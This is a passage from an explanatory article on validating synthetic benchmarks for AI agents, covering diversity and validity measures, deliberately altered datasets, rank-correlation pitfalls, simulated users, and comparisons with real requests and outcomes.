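Diversity can be measured without real data. The main measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many completely different tasks would be as varied as the generated set. It is 1 if all the tasks are identical and equals the number of tasks if no two have anything in common. A second measure is highest when the tasks are spread evenly over categories the developer chooses, such as cities and types of tourist attraction.

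### Damaging a dataset on purpose

To find out whether these measures detect faults, Wang and colleagues altered three existing benchmarks in controlled ways. T1 contains 225 conversations about tourist attractions. The BFCL set has 200 multi-turn tasks, and ACP has 260 planning questions that don't involve tools. The alterations included:

- masking some of the words in the instructions and having a language model fill the gaps;
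- filling part of the dataset with copies of a single task;
- having a model write new tasks from up to five examples;
- replacing correct tool calls or answers with wrong ones.

The validity measure passed its test because the share of tasks judged valid fell about as fast as the share of wrong calls or answers in T1 rose. The table shows some other results for T1. The tool-order distance compares which tool follows each pair of earlier calls.

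| Version of T1 | Variety of instructions (Vendi) | Tool-order distance | Average difference in success rate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 0 | 0 points | 1.0 |
| 50% of words masked | 14.9 | 0.05 | 5.6 points | 1.0 |
| 70% masked | 18.0 | 0.17 | 14.7 points | 0.5 |
| 90% masked | 25.0 | 0.14 | 16.0 points | 1.0 |
| New tasks, no examples | 21.8 | 0.35 | 3.3 points | 0.5 |
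| One instruction repeated throughout | 1.0 | 0.24 | 18.3 points | 1.0 |

Wang and colleagues note that the ranking mostly held as masking increased, even though the order of tool calls drifted from the original. They attribute this to larger models continuing to outperform smaller ones. They conclude that no single measure is enough, and the table supports this. Among the altered versions shown, the tasks written without examples came closest to the original's difficulty but had the least similar tool order.

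The last row shows most clearly why relying on rank agreement is risky. A dataset that repeats one instruction 225 times has almost none of the original's content, yet it ranked the agents in the same order as the original. Repeating one question on ACP also preserved the order, although the success rates differed from the original rates by 45.5 points on average.

Diversity measures can conflict. Masking 90% of the words raised T1's Vendi score from 9.8 to 25.0 but lowered the diversity measure based on cities and attraction types from 4.26 to 2.55. The wording of the instructions became more varied, while the instructions became concentrated on fewer kinds of request.

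### How far the rankings really held

The ranking held less well on ACP and BFCL than on T1. Masking, copying and writing new tasks produced 19 altered versions of each dataset. The ranking matched the original exactly on 11 versions of T1, seven of ACP and two of BFCL. Random rankings would match on about three of the 19, so the results for T1 and ACP are better than chance, but those for BFCL are not.

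On BFCL, two models adjacent in the ranking swapped places at every masking level above zero. Light masking also changed which tools followed which, with a distance of 0.68 when 10% of the words were masked and only 0.76 when 90% were.

Part of the measured difference may be noise. With no words masked, the BFCL data was identical to the original on every measure of its instructions and tool calls, but the agents' success rates still differed by 14.6 points on average. At 90% masking the difference was 25.0 points, so masking can account for only about ten of those points.

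All these correlations come from three small agents, with one, four and eight billion parameters. The largest, Llama 3.1 8B, also wrote the stored tool calls and answers for the altered tasks, so its mistakes could count as correct and help it keep its place in the ranking.

Wang and colleagues also generated new T1 tasks with NeMo, Nvidia's tool for making synthetic data, using the small model Nemotron. They varied the temperature, which here controls how random the generated text is. The success rates show what a rank correlation can hide:

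| Tasks | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T1 | 100% | 63.6% | 96.0% |
| Nemotron, temperature 0.1 | 100% | 56.4% | 64.4% |
| Nemotron, temperature 0.5 | 100% | 32.0% | 29.7% |

At the lower temperature, the rank correlation was 1.0, although agent 3's score fell by 32 points and its lead over agent 2 shrank from 32 points to eight. At the higher temperature, agent 2 led agent 3 by 2.3 points, which reversed their order and lowered the correlation to 0.5. Agent 1 solved every task in all three versions, so only the order of the other two could change.

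SynAE's measures are more useful for finding what is wrong with a dataset. In one example, Wang and colleagues removed 90% of the T1 tasks that involved certain types of attraction, which cut the overall diversity score from 0.72 to 0.48. Replacing keywords in the remaining instructions raised it to 0.65, but validity fell from 1.0 to 0.82 because a request about sport might now lead to a reply about museums. Generating new tasks with GPT-4o-mini brought diversity to 0.70 and kept validity at 0.99 and fidelity at 0.94.

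All the data that these experiments treat as real comes from existing benchmarks. High fidelity to T1 means that new tasks resemble T1, which may differ from what tourists ask. The agents also work through stored conversations, so an unusual reply doesn't change what the user says next. Wang and colleagues leave interactive environments, such as those in the τ-bench family, to future work.

### Generated and hand-made airline tasks

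TASTE's generated tasks and τ²-bench's hand-made tasks use the same airline tools, so they can be compared directly in an interactive environment. Keren and colleagues published results for five agents on both sets of tasks, with two different simulated users. The rank correlation calculated from the agents' success rates on the two sets is 0.82 when GPT-5.2 plays the user and −0.10 when Gemini-3-Flash does.

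Neither figure is precise, because each set had 50 tasks and there were only five agents. But the contrast shows that agreement depends on the whole test, including the simulated user, not just on who wrote the tasks. A developer who tried only one simulated user could have reported either strong agreement or none, depending on which one they chose.

Low agreement with the hand-made tasks does not show that the generated tasks are worse. Keren and colleagues set out to write harder and more varied tasks, which may reveal weaknesses that the hand-made tasks miss. Finding out which ranking is more useful would require a third measure, such as the agents' success with real customers.

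### Searching for agents with generated and realistic queries

*AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) compares generated and human-written requests, but it ranks methods of finding a suitable agent among nearly 10,000 rather than the agents themselves. GPT-5.2 wrote the queries from the agents' documentation. As a check, Wu and colleagues tried 200 queries from two existing benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and the Finance Agent Benchmark.

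The paper concludes that the generated queries rank the methods in the same order as the realistic queries, though scores are lower on the realistic ones. This holds for some methods but not for BM25, which matches words and gives rare ones more weight. The table compares BM25 with BGE, which matches by meaning. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when suitable agents appear nearer the top of the first five results.

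| Queries | BM25 | BGE |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, for a single agent | 0.297 | 0.330 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.022 | 0.191 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 0.047 | 0.166 |

The scores on the generated queries come from searches of the agents' full documentation, which may not exactly match the set-up for the other two rows. Even so, BM25 is close to BGE on the generated queries but far behind it on both realistic sets, where it came sixth of seven methods.

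The likely reason is that the generated queries borrow words from the documentation that BM25 searches. If GPT-5.2 writes a query after reading that an agent makes "hierarchical mind maps", the query can easily repeat that phrase. Agent benchmarks have the same problem when a request repeats the wording of a tool's description.

The two realistic sets also rank the seven methods somewhat differently, with a rank correlation of 0.64, so the generated queries couldn't have matched both rankings perfectly. The sets are realistic only in a limited sense, since few people looking for an agent would type in a question from an academic exam.

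### What agreement with human judges validates

Shen and colleagues report that TaskBench's results correlate highly with human evaluation, which is evidence about its scoring. If a program's scores match people's judgments of which answers are good, a developer can use the program instead of paying people to grade every answer.

Agreement between people and the program on verdicts doesn't show that the requests are worth testing. If every task at the airline desk followed the unlikely path from booking to refund, people and the program could agree on every verdict, and the benchmark would still reveal little about ordinary calls. To validate the tasks, the developer would have to compare them with requests from real callers, or compare the agents' benchmark scores with their results on real requests.

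Across 500 cases, AgentSearchBench's model judge agreed almost perfectly with human annotators on whether an agent had done what a query asked (a kappa of 0.93). But BM25's results changed sharply between generated and realistic queries, which reliable judging can't prevent.

### Comparing tasks with real requests

A company with logs can compare generated requests with those it receives. In the two sets of Pega questions, real users' questions were often general or vague, while GPT-4o's were narrow and technical. However, even these logs don't show every request as it arrived, because an expert filtered one of the sets to keep only the questions that seemed relevant and sensible.

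A company without logs can collect examples from people who do the work. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* with social workers who use a chatbot to prepare for meetings with teachers. The social workers helped define who uses the chatbot, what every prompt contains and what varies between prompts. A language model then wrote test prompts from that description and some examples.

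Truong and colleagues measure how closely the content of the generated prompts resembles that of the examples with

realism = 1 − (d − d_near) / (d_far − d_near),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The programme converts each prompt into an embedding and calculates the distance d between the generated prompts and the examples. The value d_near is the typical distance between random resamples of the examples themselves, and d_far is the distance from the examples to random points. If d is 0.4, d_near is 0.2 and d_far is 1.0, the realism score is 0.75.

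Random points don't resemble text, so almost any fluent prompt about a classroom might score well above zero. This makes the score better for comparing two sets of generated prompts than for deciding whether either is realistic enough. Truong and colleagues also asked six of the social workers, who consistently found the new prompts more realistic than those from a simpler method that used a two-sentence description and examples. These prompts were for a chatbot, but an airline could ask its call-centre staff to review generated requests in the same way.

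### Testing whether scores predict success in use

Even with realistic requests, a benchmark may not predict how well agents do in real use. None of the comparisons above measures performance after deployment. A direct test would run the same agents on the generated tasks and with real customers, then compare the results.

The airline would first have to define success for real calls, which have no gold solution. It could check whether the customer received the right ticket, whether the agent broke a rule, and whether the customer had to call again about the same problem. It should also assign callers to agents at random. If one agent received mostly simple bookings and another mostly refunds, the difference in their success rates would partly reflect the mix of calls.

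A benchmark can be useful even if its success rate differs from the rate in real use. If AI agents' success rate were consistently 20 points higher with an airline's callers than on the generated tasks, the airline could adjust for the difference. But it would need real outcomes to measure that difference, and it couldn't assume that the same difference applies elsewhere. GPT-5's scores on τ²-bench and WildToolBench, for example, are far apart, although both benchmarks test tool use.

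Ranking agents by their results with callers would take many calls. The airline would need about 1,350 per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 93%. Measuring the correlation between benchmark scores and real success would also take many agents. With ten, a measured correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.95. With 30, the interval would still run from about 0.6 to 0.9, and few companies could try 30 agents on their customers.

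A more practical test would compare each agent's results across kinds of request. If an agent does well on generated bookings and badly on generated refunds, the airline can check whether the same is true of real ones. Five agents and 20 kinds of request would give 100 comparisons. These wouldn't be independent, because some kinds of request are hard for every agent. But they would show whether the benchmark identifies the work that an agent can't yet do.
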